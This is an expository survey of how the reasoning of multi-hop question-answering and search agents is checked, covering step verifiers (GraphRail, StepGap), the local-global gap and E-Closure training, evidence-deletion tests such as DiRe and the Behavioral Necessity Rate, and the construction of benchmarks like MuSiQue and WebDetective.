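SAFE still relies on a language model's judgment of each step. GraphRail, the system presented in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026), uses language models only to extract triples and applies fixed rules to reach the verdict. It checks search agents, which alternate between reasoning and searching for documents. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, searches and results.

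GraphRail builds three graphs, each a set of triples. The question graph contains what the agent has to find out, with placeholders for the unknowns. For the lighthouse question, it would be (X, designed, Orrin Lighthouse) and (X, comes from, Y). The document graph contains the facts in the retrieved documents, and the reasoning graph contains the claims in the agent's current step.

The rules then look for a match to each question triple in the other two graphs. GraphRail picks the three most similar candidates and scores each one field by field, leaving out the unknowns. The score of a candidate c for a requirement q is that of its worst field:

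A(q, c) = min over known fields f of s_f(q, c)

Here s_f is the similarity of the two entries in field f, and a match needs a score of at least 0.60. Suppose the system has filled in X and is looking for (Clara Venn, comes from, Y). The triple (Tomas Brill, comes from, Porto) has the right relation but the wrong person, so its similarities might be 1.0 and 0.3. Their average, 0.65, would wrongly count as a match, while the minimum, 0.3, is below the threshold.

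Each requirement then gets one of six diagnoses. The last column shows what each would mean for the requirement that Venn comes from Y.

| Diagnosis | Match in the documents | Match in the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes | Yes, with a different value | The documents give Bergen and the agent writes Oslo |
| Unsupported | No | Yes, with a value | The agent writes Oslo before finding any source |
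| Grounded | Yes | Yes, with no conflict | Both give Bergen |
| Unused | Yes | No | The agent has the document but never uses it |
| Open | No | Yes, without a value | The agent notes that it still has to find Venn's home |
| Missing | No | No | The agent has neither looked for her home nor found it |

GraphRail also checks other concrete claims in the reasoning, even if the question didn't require them. When it audits a finished trajectory, it compares each step only with documents the agent had retrieved by that step, so a lucky guess doesn't count as grounded just because a later search confirms it. It marks the whole trajectory as faulty if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if any requirement is still missing at the end.

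### How often a right answer hides a fault

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Jeon and colleagues labeled 500 trajectories per dataset by hand, guided by a language model's suggestions. The trajectories came from Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The table covers only those that ended in the right answer.

| Reasoning behind a right answer | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
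|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Claim with no evidence behind it | 11.3% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Claim wrongly drawn from an irrelevant document | 4.3% | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Faulty reasoning despite having the gold document | 2.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.6% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, more than half of the right answers came from faulty trajectories. Search-R1 answered only 11.2% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so that column is based on about 56 trajectories and could easily be off by ten points. Search-R1 is also weak by current standards.

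### A detector that flags almost everything

Jeon and colleagues report that GraphRail catches far more faulty trajectories than other verifiers. On Search-R1 trajectories for HotpotQA, with a 4-billion-parameter model extracting the triples, it caught 96.0% of the faulty ones, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4.1-mini prompted as a judge.

However, high recall is easy to get when most trajectories are faulty. According to the hand labels, 54.8% of the trajectories were faulty on HotpotQA, 82.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 93.8% on MuSiQue. If a share p is faulty, a program that flags every trajectory has a precision of p, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The hand labels and the verifier scores can be compared directly because both cover the same 500 trajectories per dataset, and the reported recalls fit the numbers of faulty trajectories (274, 413 and 469). The last two columns are calculated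 from the reported precision and recall.

| Dataset | Verifier | Precision | F1 | Faulty trajectories accepted | Sound trajectories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Flag everything | 54.8 | 70.8 | 0% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | GraphRail | 58.1 | 72.4 | 4% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8 | 67.0 | 44% | 14% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Flag everything | 82.6 | 90.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GraphRail | 87.4 | 89.1 | 9% | 62% |
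| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 97.0 | 75.8 | 38% | 9% |
| MuSiQue | Flag everything | 93.8 | 96.8 | 0% | 100% |
| MuSiQue | GraphRail | 94.3 | 96.4 | 1% | 90% |
| MuSiQue | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0 | 75.3 | 39% | 19% |

GraphRail beats the flag-everything program by 1.6 points of F1 on HotpotQA and loses to it on the other two datasets. On MuSiQue, GraphRail passed only 3 of the 31 sound trajectories. Jeon and colleagues prefer F6, which weights recall much more heavily than precision, because a missed error can corrupt everything after it. Flagging everything beats GraphRail on all three datasets by F6, scoring 97.8, 99.4 and 99.8 against GraphRail's 94.3, 90.7 and 98.4.

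Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed. It removes this advantage because flagging everything always scores 50%. On this measure, GraphRail scores 56%, 64% and 54%, and GPT-4.1-mini scores 71%, 77% and 71%. GPT-4.1-mini, the plain language-model judge, therefore separates faulty trajectories from sound ones better than GraphRail, though it misses about 40% of the faulty ones.

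GraphRail's diagnoses may be more useful as advice than as verdicts. Jeon and colleagues turned each diagnosis into a fixed message and gave it to the agent before its next move. With the 7-billion-parameter extractor, these messages raised Search-R1's share of exactly correct answers from 38.8% to 46.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with smaller gains on the other datasets. A false alarm does less harm here because it may lead only to an extra search. But with ReAct, an agent that writes its actions in a stricter format, accuracy fell by almost two points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose by about three on MuSiQue. The baseline agents received no messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the content of the messages mattered.

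### StepGap's five stages

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already described the flag-everything problem in May. The problem affects a common score that counts a success whenever a checker flags any step of a wrongly answered question. When 84% of answers are wrong, a checker that flags every step gets an F1 of 0.91. Two of the paper's own variants flagged about 95% of steps and scored 91.4 out of 100, but their balanced accuracy was no better than chance.

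Their checker, StepGap, splits the work between a language model and an entailment model. The language model handles the first three stages, which require open-ended reading:

- Stage A checks whether the step is about the right entity and relation, before looking at any evidence.
- Stage B applies to steps that say the answer can't be determined, and checks whether the evidence really leaves it open.
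- Stage C checks whether the retrieved text is about the right entity and copies out a short supporting quote.

In Stage D, the entailment model compares the quote with the step's claim. If Stage C found no quote for a final answer, Stage E looks for support in text the agent retrieved earlier. It checks those earlier texts one at a time, which repeats the problem Kumar measured. A step that fails gets one of three labels. The agent should retract the claim if it is contradicted, search again if the evidence is irrelevant, and look for a connecting fact if the evidence is relevant but not enough. Ji and colleagues also use these labels as a training reward.

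StepGap had an F1 of 72.0 on 181 steps labeled by people, against 70.1 for a version that used the language model at every stage, a difference within the noise. Ji and colleagues put more weight on the effect of removing stages. Every removal made StepGap worse, while three of four removals improved the all-language-model version, which suggests that the errors in that version's stages had been offsetting one another.

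F1 is also a weak measure here. People found a gap in 59% of the steps, so a verifier that flagged every step should get an F1 of about 74. The variants that flagged about 95% of steps scored at most 69, which is hard to reconcile with the F1 formula.

### Supported chains that still fail

Even a verifier that made no mistakes about support would accept some bad chains. Chu and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B, which was asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. The model correctly writes that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. Then it answers "Please Give".

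Every step is supported, and the chain contains all the facts it needs. The error is between the last step and the answer, so more evidence or more reasoning would not fix it.

Chu and colleagues define three properties that a response should have. Let the response y consist of a chain of steps s₁, …, s_T and an answer a, and let D be the evidence. Local soundness is a product over the steps:

L(y) = ∏ ℓ(sₜ | D, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

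Here ℓ is 1 for a supported step and 0 for an unsupported one, so a single unsupported step makes L equal to 0. The product leaves out headings, plans and other steps that make no claim.

Alignment, A(y), is 1 if the chain pursues what the question asked for. Closure, C(y), is 1 if the chain's claims, taken as true, establish the answer the model gave. The response is globally sufficient if both hold:

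G(y) = A(y) · C(y)

The lighthouse chain has L = 0 because of Oslo, but A = 1 and C = 1. The *Moonstruck* response has L = 1, A = 1 and C = 0. Chu and colleagues call the combination of L = 1 and G = 0 the local-global gap.

Their 2,598 annotated responses come from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B, each answering the 866 questions that survived the human screening. Two people labeled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the model's answer, then judged closure, and saw the gold answer only at the end. This kept the answer's correctness from influencing how they judged the reasoning. The two labelers disagreed on at least one point in nearly a third of the responses, mostly about whether a step had support, and another person settled those cases.

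| | Pursues the question and establishes the answer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Every step supported | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one step unsupported | 371 | 168 |

A perfect check of support would accept the 2,059 responses in the top row, and 145 of them (7.0%) would still fail. Of those failures, 132 also have a wrong answer, more than a quarter of all wrong answers in the study.

Chu and colleagues divide the 145 into three groups. In 69, as in the *Moonstruck* case, the chain establishes the gold answer but the model gives a different one. In 51, the chain pursues the wrong target, as it would if the model worked out where Tomas Brill comes from. In the remaining 25, the chain stops too early, for example when the model identifies Venn and then answers "Norway" without establishing where she comes from.

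Chu and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could find these failures. They used three existing methods for checking claims against evidence, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, and added two judges. The alignment judge receives only the question and the chain. The closure judge is an entailment model that takes the chain as its premise and "the answer to the question is a" as its hypothesis. They set each detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 good responses. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that each detector caught.

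| Detector | All 145 gap cases | Wrong target | Stops short | Answer doesn't match the chain | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0% | 9.8% | 20.0% | 8.7% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | 9.7% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | 42.1% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 17.4% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | 42.8% | 13.7% | 64.0% | 56.5% | 13.7% |

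Every step in the gap cases has support, so an ideal evidence checker would flag none of those steps. The evidence checkers' low scores on these cases are therefore not really a defect. A stronger evidence checker won't solve the problem and might even catch fewer of these cases.

The alignment and closure judges do much better, each mainly on the failure it was built for, but each still misses more than half of the cases. The alignment judge also caught more responses with unsupported steps than RAGAS did, although it was not given the evidence. About a quarter of those responses also pursued the wrong target. In the rest, the judge may be responding to general signs of muddled reasoning.

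This test didn't include SAFE, GraphRail or StepGap, which all check more than support. SAFE's "wrong conclusion" check tests closure and should catch the *Moonstruck* answer, while its "off-topic" check and StepGap's Stage A check for a wrong target. GraphRail compares the reasoning with the question, but its rules compare claims with requirements, not the final answer with the chain. It would probably mark every requirement in the *Moonstruck* response as grounded.

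### Training a model to close the gap

Instead of adding more detectors, Chu and colleagues tried to train the failure out of the model. Their method, E-Closure, uses pairs of examples that differ in one respect. Applied to the lighthouse question, it would work like this:

- Change the evidence so that Venn comes from Gdańsk, Poland. The step about her home should change with it.
- Keep the evidence and ask for her city instead of her country. The chain should now work toward the city.
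- Keep the question and the original evidence, but give the model the chain that ends in Poland. The answer should follow the chain.

Each change also has to work in reverse, which makes six comparisons. In each one, the model should find the matching output more probable than the other one. Let ℓ(z | u) be the average log-probability per token of output z given input u, with z⁺ the matching output and z⁻ the other. The margin is

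Δ = ℓ(z⁺ | u) − ℓ(z⁻ | u)

and training penalizes the model when Δ is below 0.5. At that value, the tokens of the matching output are on average about 1.65 times as probable. The full loss adds the average of the six penalties to an ordinary training loss on the original response and two edited ones:

Loss = L_gen + λ · average of h(0.5 − Δ)

L_gen is the ordinary loss, λ is a weight set to 1, and h is a smooth function that falls toward zero once the margin exceeds 0.5. Testing both directions matters because a model that always preferred "Norway" would pass half of the comparisons without using the input.

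The language model GPT-5.6 Sol built the examples and checked them. Of 23,000 source questions, 2,852 passed every check, and 2,566 of those went into training. People audited 300 of the 2,852 and found 290 of them sound.

The table compares E-Closure with ordinary training on the original responses, the same training with edited responses added, and a method that applies margins to whole responses. The figures are averages over the three datasets and three models.

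| Training | Right answers | Every step supported | Supported and globally sufficient | Local-global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Original responses | 87.8% | 92.6% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Original and edited responses | 88.7% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
| Margins on whole responses | 90.5% | 92.9% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

Ordinary training made the models much better at writing supported steps but doubled the rate of the gap. A team that tracked only accuracy and step support would have seen both improve and missed the doubling. E-Closure avoided most of the increase. Its rate is still higher than the untrained models', partly because many more of its chains pass the support test, and only those can count as gap cases. As a share of supported chains, the gap fell slightly, from about 7.2% to 6.5%.

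On MuSiQue, 12% to 19% of the responses from E-Closure models had supported steps but still failed, compared with at most 3% on the other two datasets. In a separate test, the models often failed to change their chain when the question changed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they preferred the right chain in both directions only 59.9% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol both built the training data and graded these results, which raises the same concern as with SAFE's judge. On the 2,598 responses that people had labeled, it found 126 of the 145 gap cases and wrongly flagged 11 others, so its grades are reasonably close to human ones. However, those responses came from models it had not helped to train.

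Comparing the chain with the answer also rewards the model for answering "Poland" when the chain contains Poland but the evidence still supports Norway. The trained models did this on every pair tested. Their answers follow from their reasoning more reliably, so an unsupported step is also more likely to affect the answer.

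## Deleting evidence to see whether a hop was needed

To test whether a hop was needed, researchers delete its evidence and ask the question again. This test grew out of two 2019 papers, which showed that models unable to combine paragraphs could still do well on HotpotQA.

### Multi-hop questions answered in one hop

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, used BERT, a language model, to read each of a question's ten paragraphs separately. The model took an answer from each paragraph and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This gave an F1 of 67.1 out of 100, against 69.8 for the best system in the comparison. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the answer key, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit.

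People, too, could often answer without the full chain of evidence. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 on 200 bridge questions. Others, who saw the gold paragraph containing the answer but not the one leading to it, scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why. They set aside 4 with wrong or ambiguous answers.

| Finding | Questions | Example |
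|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught? The paragraphs mention several universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The *Kiss and Tell* question. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position. |
| More clues than needed | 26 | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? It had only one founder. |
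| Never multi-hop | 8 | When did the band Poison release a certain album? |

Better distractors could fix the 35 questions in the second row, but the Kaiser question needs only one hop whatever paragraphs come with it. Finding better distractors was also hard. When the researchers chose paragraphs that were especially likely to mislead the one-paragraph model, its F1 fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after training on distractors of the same kind. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from the distractors being unfamiliar, not from the questions needing the other hop.

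Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran a similar test on single sentences. Their model scored each sentence without seeing the others and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question is about the head-office city of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The sentence containing the answer, Delhi, shares so many words with the question that a model can find it directly. Picking the right sentence is easier than picking the answer within it, so 57.2% probably overstates how many questions a one-hop model could answer.

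They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model given the question and options but no text chose correctly 68.0% of the time, and the best model trained on that format with the text reached 70.0%. The wrong options were random entities from the documents, so the right one probably often stood out by its type.

### DiRe: combining answers from incomplete evidence

These experiments show that a one-hop model can answer many of the questions, but a model that reads all ten paragraphs might still connect them properly. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces a test that works on any model. DiRe stands for "disconnected reasoning", in which a model finds each fact without using the others.

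For a question with supporting facts F and full text C, the test has three stages:

1. Split F into two groups, F₁ and F₂, with at least one fact in each.
2. Ask the question with F₂ removed from C, then again with F₁ removed.
3. Keep the answer in which the model has more confidence.

If that answer is right, the model could have reached it without seeing all the facts together. In the lighthouse example, suppose the model answers "Norway" with confidence 0.6 when E1 is missing, and "Portugal" with confidence 0.3 when E2 is missing. The test keeps "Norway" and counts the question as open to disconnected reasoning. A set of n facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is one way for two facts and seven for four, and the question counts as open to disconnected reasoning if any split gives a right answer.

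Trivedi and colleagues then took, for each question, the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on this test. This estimates how much of the ordinary score could come from disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a strong model in 2020, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, and only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the estimate. A much simpler model had roughly the same remainder, so most of XLNet's apparent progress over it came from better disconnected reasoning.

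The test also gave the expected result for a version of XLNet restricted to one paragraph at a time, which scored nearly the same on the ordinary questions and on the split evidence.

In a harder version of the dataset, models must also recognize when the evidence is incomplete. A model gets credit for an answer only if it also labels the complete and incomplete versions of the text correctly. An XLNet trained specifically for disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original answer task but 40.7 on the harder version.

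Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that DiRe is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts and connects it properly to the rest. They also warn that a model may behave differently with partial text than with the full text. Both problems also affect later deletion tests.

### Leave-one-out deletion and the Behavioral Necessity Rate

DiRe gives one verdict per question. Tao and colleagues, in September 2026, tested each hop separately by having models answer under three conditions:

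- **Full:** the model receives all the text.
- **Drop-one:** the evidence for one hop is missing. The test repeats this for every hop.
- **Control:** a similar amount of background text is missing, but all the gold evidence is present.

Comparing Full with Drop-one shows whether a hop is behaviorally necessary for the model, but not whether it is conceptually necessary.

The summary measure is the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). Let I⁺ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly in Full, and Hᵢ the set of hops in question i. Let Dᵢₕ be 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

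BNR = (1/|I⁺|) · Σ_{i ∈ I⁺} [ (1/|Hᵢ|) · Σ_{h ∈ Hᵢ} (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

The inner sum gives the share of a question's deletions that make the model fail. The outer sum averages those shares over the questions. Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Answer in Full | Deletions that cause failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two hops | Right | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| B, four hops | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
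| C, three hops | Wrong | Excluded | None |

The BNR is (1.00 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. Pooling all six deletions for A and B would give 3/6 = 0.5, because B would count twice as much as A. Question C is excluded because a model that fails with all the evidence will usually fail with less. Counting C as a question with three fatal deletions would raise the BNR to 0.75 and make the model appear to depend more on the evidence because it was worse at the task.

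For a two-hop question, DiRe and Drop-one give the model the same two incomplete texts if they remove the same evidence, but they score the answers differently, so the two measures are not directly comparable. If the model answers correctly after one deletion but not the other, the question contributes 0.5 to the BNR, whereas DiRe counts the whole question as disconnected if the model was more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one.

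### The audit of five benchmarks

Tao and colleagues ran this test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, and the percentages are averages over the three models. Two of the five benchmarks are adversarial. FalseCoTQA, used here with MuSiQue questions, adds false chains of reasoning to the text, and Plausible Distractors adds two paragraphs containing a false chain to HotpotQA questions.

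| Benchmark | Questions | Full | Drop-one | Control | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 300 | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 300 | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 | 48.9 |

On HotpotQA, removing the evidence for a hop turned a right answer into a wrong one only about one time in six. Even on the adversarial benchmarks, the models still answered correctly after more than half of the deletions.

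The researchers removed a whole gold paragraph on MuSiQue, but only the marked supporting sentences from one article on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The rest of that paragraph may have contained useful hints, which could explain part of the gap between 27.4% and 17%.

The higher BNRs on the adversarial benchmarks also need careful interpretation, because the false chains stayed in the text after the deletion. A model that had lost part of the true chain could still take a wrong answer from a false one. Some models may have been able to produce the right answer but followed the false chain instead.

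The Control, which deletes background text instead of gold evidence, shows that losing just any text of that length would not have done the same damage. On MuSiQue, the amount removed matched the corresponding gold deletion to within five tokens (words or parts of words) or 5%, whichever was larger. Of the answers that were right in Full, 97% to 98% stayed right when background text was deleted, compared with 73% to 76% when gold evidence was deleted. General disruption and variation between runs therefore account for only about 3 percentage points of the failures.

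On FalseCoTQA, this explanation is harder to rule out, because DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 55.8% when the researchers removed an ordinary distractor. The Control also matches the amount of text but not its position, and it can't explain why so many answers survive the loss of gold evidence.

### Why an answer survives

There are at least three explanations for survival, with different consequences for the dataset and for the model.

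| Explanation | Consequence for the dataset | Consequence for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The question may be sound, but it can't test whether this model reads that evidence | It knows the answer or one of the facts, and may still have joined the hops properly |
| An unannotated second source | The gold evidence is incomplete | It may have read the text and reasoned correctly |
| A guess among few candidates | The distractors or answer options are too weak | It may have skipped a hop |

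The last hop of the MuSiQue question about Billy Giles is that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Any current model can supply this fact from memory, so deleting the paragraph that states it should rarely change the answer. The model may still need the other paragraphs to find out where Giles died. An unchanged answer would then show that the model didn't need the deleted paragraph, but not that it failed to combine facts.

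Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this problem in methods that score each passage by the effect of removing it. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero because the model already knows its contents. They compared passage rankings before and after fine-tuning a model. For Llama 3 8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. However, fine-tuning can change more than what a model knows.

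The simplest way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to ask the question without any text. Tao and colleagues did not include this condition in their audit, but *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) did. Accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero, with most models answering "Unanswerable". That seems to count against memory, though a model could decline to answer even when it has memorized the answer.

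In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all questions when it had no documents, but only 18.6% of them when it had some. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. A model may therefore withhold a remembered answer when it has no text but give it in Drop-one, where most of the text remains. The audit's prompt also told the models to give only the answer, which probably discouraged them from declining.

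*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a fact appears outside the gold evidence in long documents with charts and tables, using 420 questions from two benchmarks. In the main test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact elsewhere in the document, typically a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. A language model did the annotation, and two people who checked a sample found copies it had missed, so the true rate is probably higher.

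The researchers then hid either the gold location or every known copy of the fact. The table covers answers that were right before masking. Its last column shows, for comparison, facts that appeared only in the gold location.

| Model | Answers with copies | Still right, gold hidden | Still right, all copies hidden | No copies: still right, gold hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
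| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers with copies, the model depended on the fact but not on the location marked as gold. The samples are small, but the effect is large for all four models. Removing one location tests whether that location is necessary, but testing whether the answer depends on the fact requires removing every copy. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test can show which copy the model read. GPT-6.1 Sol also kept more than half of its answers with every known copy hidden, so copies can't fully explain why answers survive deletion.

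Tao and colleagues found signs of the same problem without using any annotations. They took 100 questions from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark with long documents, and removed a random 20% of the text three separate times. If each answer depended on one place in the text, that place would survive all three deletions with probability 0.8³, or 51%. A model that guessed among the four options whenever the place was missing would keep about 61% of its right answers across all three deletions. The three models kept between 75% and 82%, which probably means that many questions had more than one route to the answer, or that the models remembered it.

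E1 is conceptually necessary in the lighthouse example, but a model that loses it and picks one of the two architects' countries at random will be right half the time. With m equally likely candidates, deleting even a perfectly necessary hop causes failure only 1 − 1/m of the time. Comparison questions often have just two candidates, so a BNR near 50% on them may be the highest a guessing model can reach.

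*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) proposes a fuller test for two-hop questions. The model answers each question with both pieces of gold evidence, with only the bridge evidence, with only the evidence containing the answer, and with neither. A right answer with neither suggests memory or a lucky guess. A right answer with only the answer's evidence could mean that the model knows the bridge or that it picked an answer of the expected type. Changing the distractors and repeating the question would help separate memory from guessing, because a guessed answer should change more often than a remembered one.

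### Why an answer fails

Failure after deletion is also ambiguous, because a weak model may be unable to make an inference that a stronger one would make from the remaining text. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes this as a video game and states that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but never states that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A model that doesn't infer this will appear to need a sentence that states it.

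The judge in the audit by Tao and colleagues marked refusals as incorrect, so a refusal after deletion raises the BNR just as a wrong answer does, even if a cautious model knows the answer and declines to give it. If two models remember the same facts but only one declines whenever a passage is missing, that model could have a BNR close to 100% while the other has a low one. Declining may be what a developer wants, but the high BNR wouldn't show that the question was free of shortcuts.

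A BNR therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the judge as well as the dataset. On FalseCoTQA, it ranged from 39.3% for Qwen to 46.4% for DeepSeek. On Plausible Distractors, the order reversed, with Qwen highest at 50.8%. All three models date from the same period, and older or stronger ones could differ much more. A dataset's BNR may also fall as newer models learn its facts, even if its questions stay the same.

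### What the model used internally

Tao and colleagues state that the BNR doesn't show whether the model internally used the hop. A model might read in E2 that Clara Venn comes from Bergen, but recall the fact when E2 is missing. Its answer would then stay the same after the deletion, even though it had used E2 in Full.

Passing the test doesn't show how the model reasoned either. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) started with 3,417 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and discarded any that their models could answer from an incomplete set of gold documents, leaving only 1,312. This filter is stricter than removing one document at a time, as *Demystifying deep search* (2025) did while building its questions.

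Meng and colleagues then gave Gemma 3 27B the two sub-questions behind each of the remaining HotpotQA questions. With everything in English, 7% of the questions it answered correctly were ones where it got the first sub-question wrong and the second right. With Chinese questions and at least one document in another language, the figure was 33%. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, since a name in the wrong script wouldn't match the answer key, but that can't explain the English cases.

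Gemma evidently used the document about the bridge entity to answer the whole question, even when it couldn't name that entity on request. Removing the document's words lowered the probability of the right answer, and adding distractors on a similar topic made the answers much worse.

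## Building question sets in which every hop is needed

Researchers can also run deletion tests while they build a dataset and throw out any question whose answer survives deletion. SAFE's screening checked only that the evidence was sufficient, while the pipelines below also try to make every piece of it necessary.

### Joining questions so that each depends on the last

In MuSiQue, an early attempt at such a question set, Trivedi and colleagues built multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. For HotpotQA, crowdworkers had written two-hop questions directly.

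They cleaned the single questions first, because a small share of errors would grow once several questions were joined. They ran five trained models on each question and removed it if no model's answer overlapped with the answer key, assuming the key was probably wrong. This step also removes sound questions that were too hard for all five models.

The next step was to find pairs of questions to join. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second, the answer to the second doesn't appear in the first, and the two rely on different paragraphs. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Three automatic checks confirmed that both mentions of a name referred to the same entity. The people who later wrote the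 combined questions removed only 8% of the pairs.

The last filter tests the link between the hops. Let qᵢ be one of the small questions, aᵢ its answer, C the paragraphs and M a strong trained model. The combined question passes if

M(qᵢ with aⱼ blanked out, C) ≠ aᵢ for every hop i that depends on a hop j

M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ for every hop i

For the Namibia question, the model receives all the paragraphs and "Who succeeded ___?" If the paragraphs describe only one succession, the model will probably answer "Pohamba", and the question fails. The lighthouse question from earlier would become "Which country does ___ come from?" Without E3, the sentence about the Portuguese architect, Norway would be the only country in the text, so this question would probably fail too.

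This filter hides the link but leaves all the evidence in place. It worked well against the models of its day. A model that could not combine information across paragraphs scored 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets.

However, the filter tested only whether M could answer a question without the text. Later models know far more and could answer some of the remaining questions from memory. That probably helps explain why most right answers on MuSiQue stayed right after deletion in the audit by Tao and colleagues.

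It also let through badly formed questions, because joining two well-formed questions can produce a badly formed one. Tao and colleagues checked by hand some MuSiQue questions that almost every model got wrong. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The answer key gives Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of his father, and all nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza." For another question, about which mountain you can see from Portland, the key accepts only one of several correct answers. Faults like these help explain why the human screeners working with Chu and colleagues rejected more than half of the MuSiQue questions they read.

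### Three checks with a language model

*Demystifying deep search* introduced WebDetective, a benchmark that tests the whole question instead of its parts. Its pipeline starts from a simple question about a Wikipedia page, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" It blocks the direct link from Kane's page to his father Graham's page and searches Wikipedia's hyperlinks for the shortest other route. This route goes from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to Nicole's husband Graham. The sentence that contains each link becomes the evidence for that hop.

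The question gives no hint of the steps needed to answer it. A conventional multi-hop version would be "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", which makes each lookup and its order explicit.

Most routes through Wikipedia are irrelevant to the question. For example, two relatives might also be connected through a university and a shared colleague, which doesn't help establish who is whose father. The pipeline therefore uses the language model Qwen3-235B to run three checks. Let q be the question, a the answer and E = {e₁, …, eₙ} the evidence sentences.

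| Check | Formula | What it throws out | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not answerable from memory | LM(q) ≠ a | Questions whose answer the model knows | Answers that other models know |
| Answerable with all the evidence | LM(q, E) = a | Routes that don't lead to the answer | Evidence that suggests the answer without proving it |
| Not answerable with any one piece missing | LM(q, E without eᵢ) ≠ a, for every i | Routes with a redundant hop | Facts that also appear elsewhere in Wikipedia |

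The Cornes question shows the weakness of the second check. Brothers can have different fathers, so the three sentences make Graham the likely answer but don't prove it. A model that gives its best guess will still pass the question.

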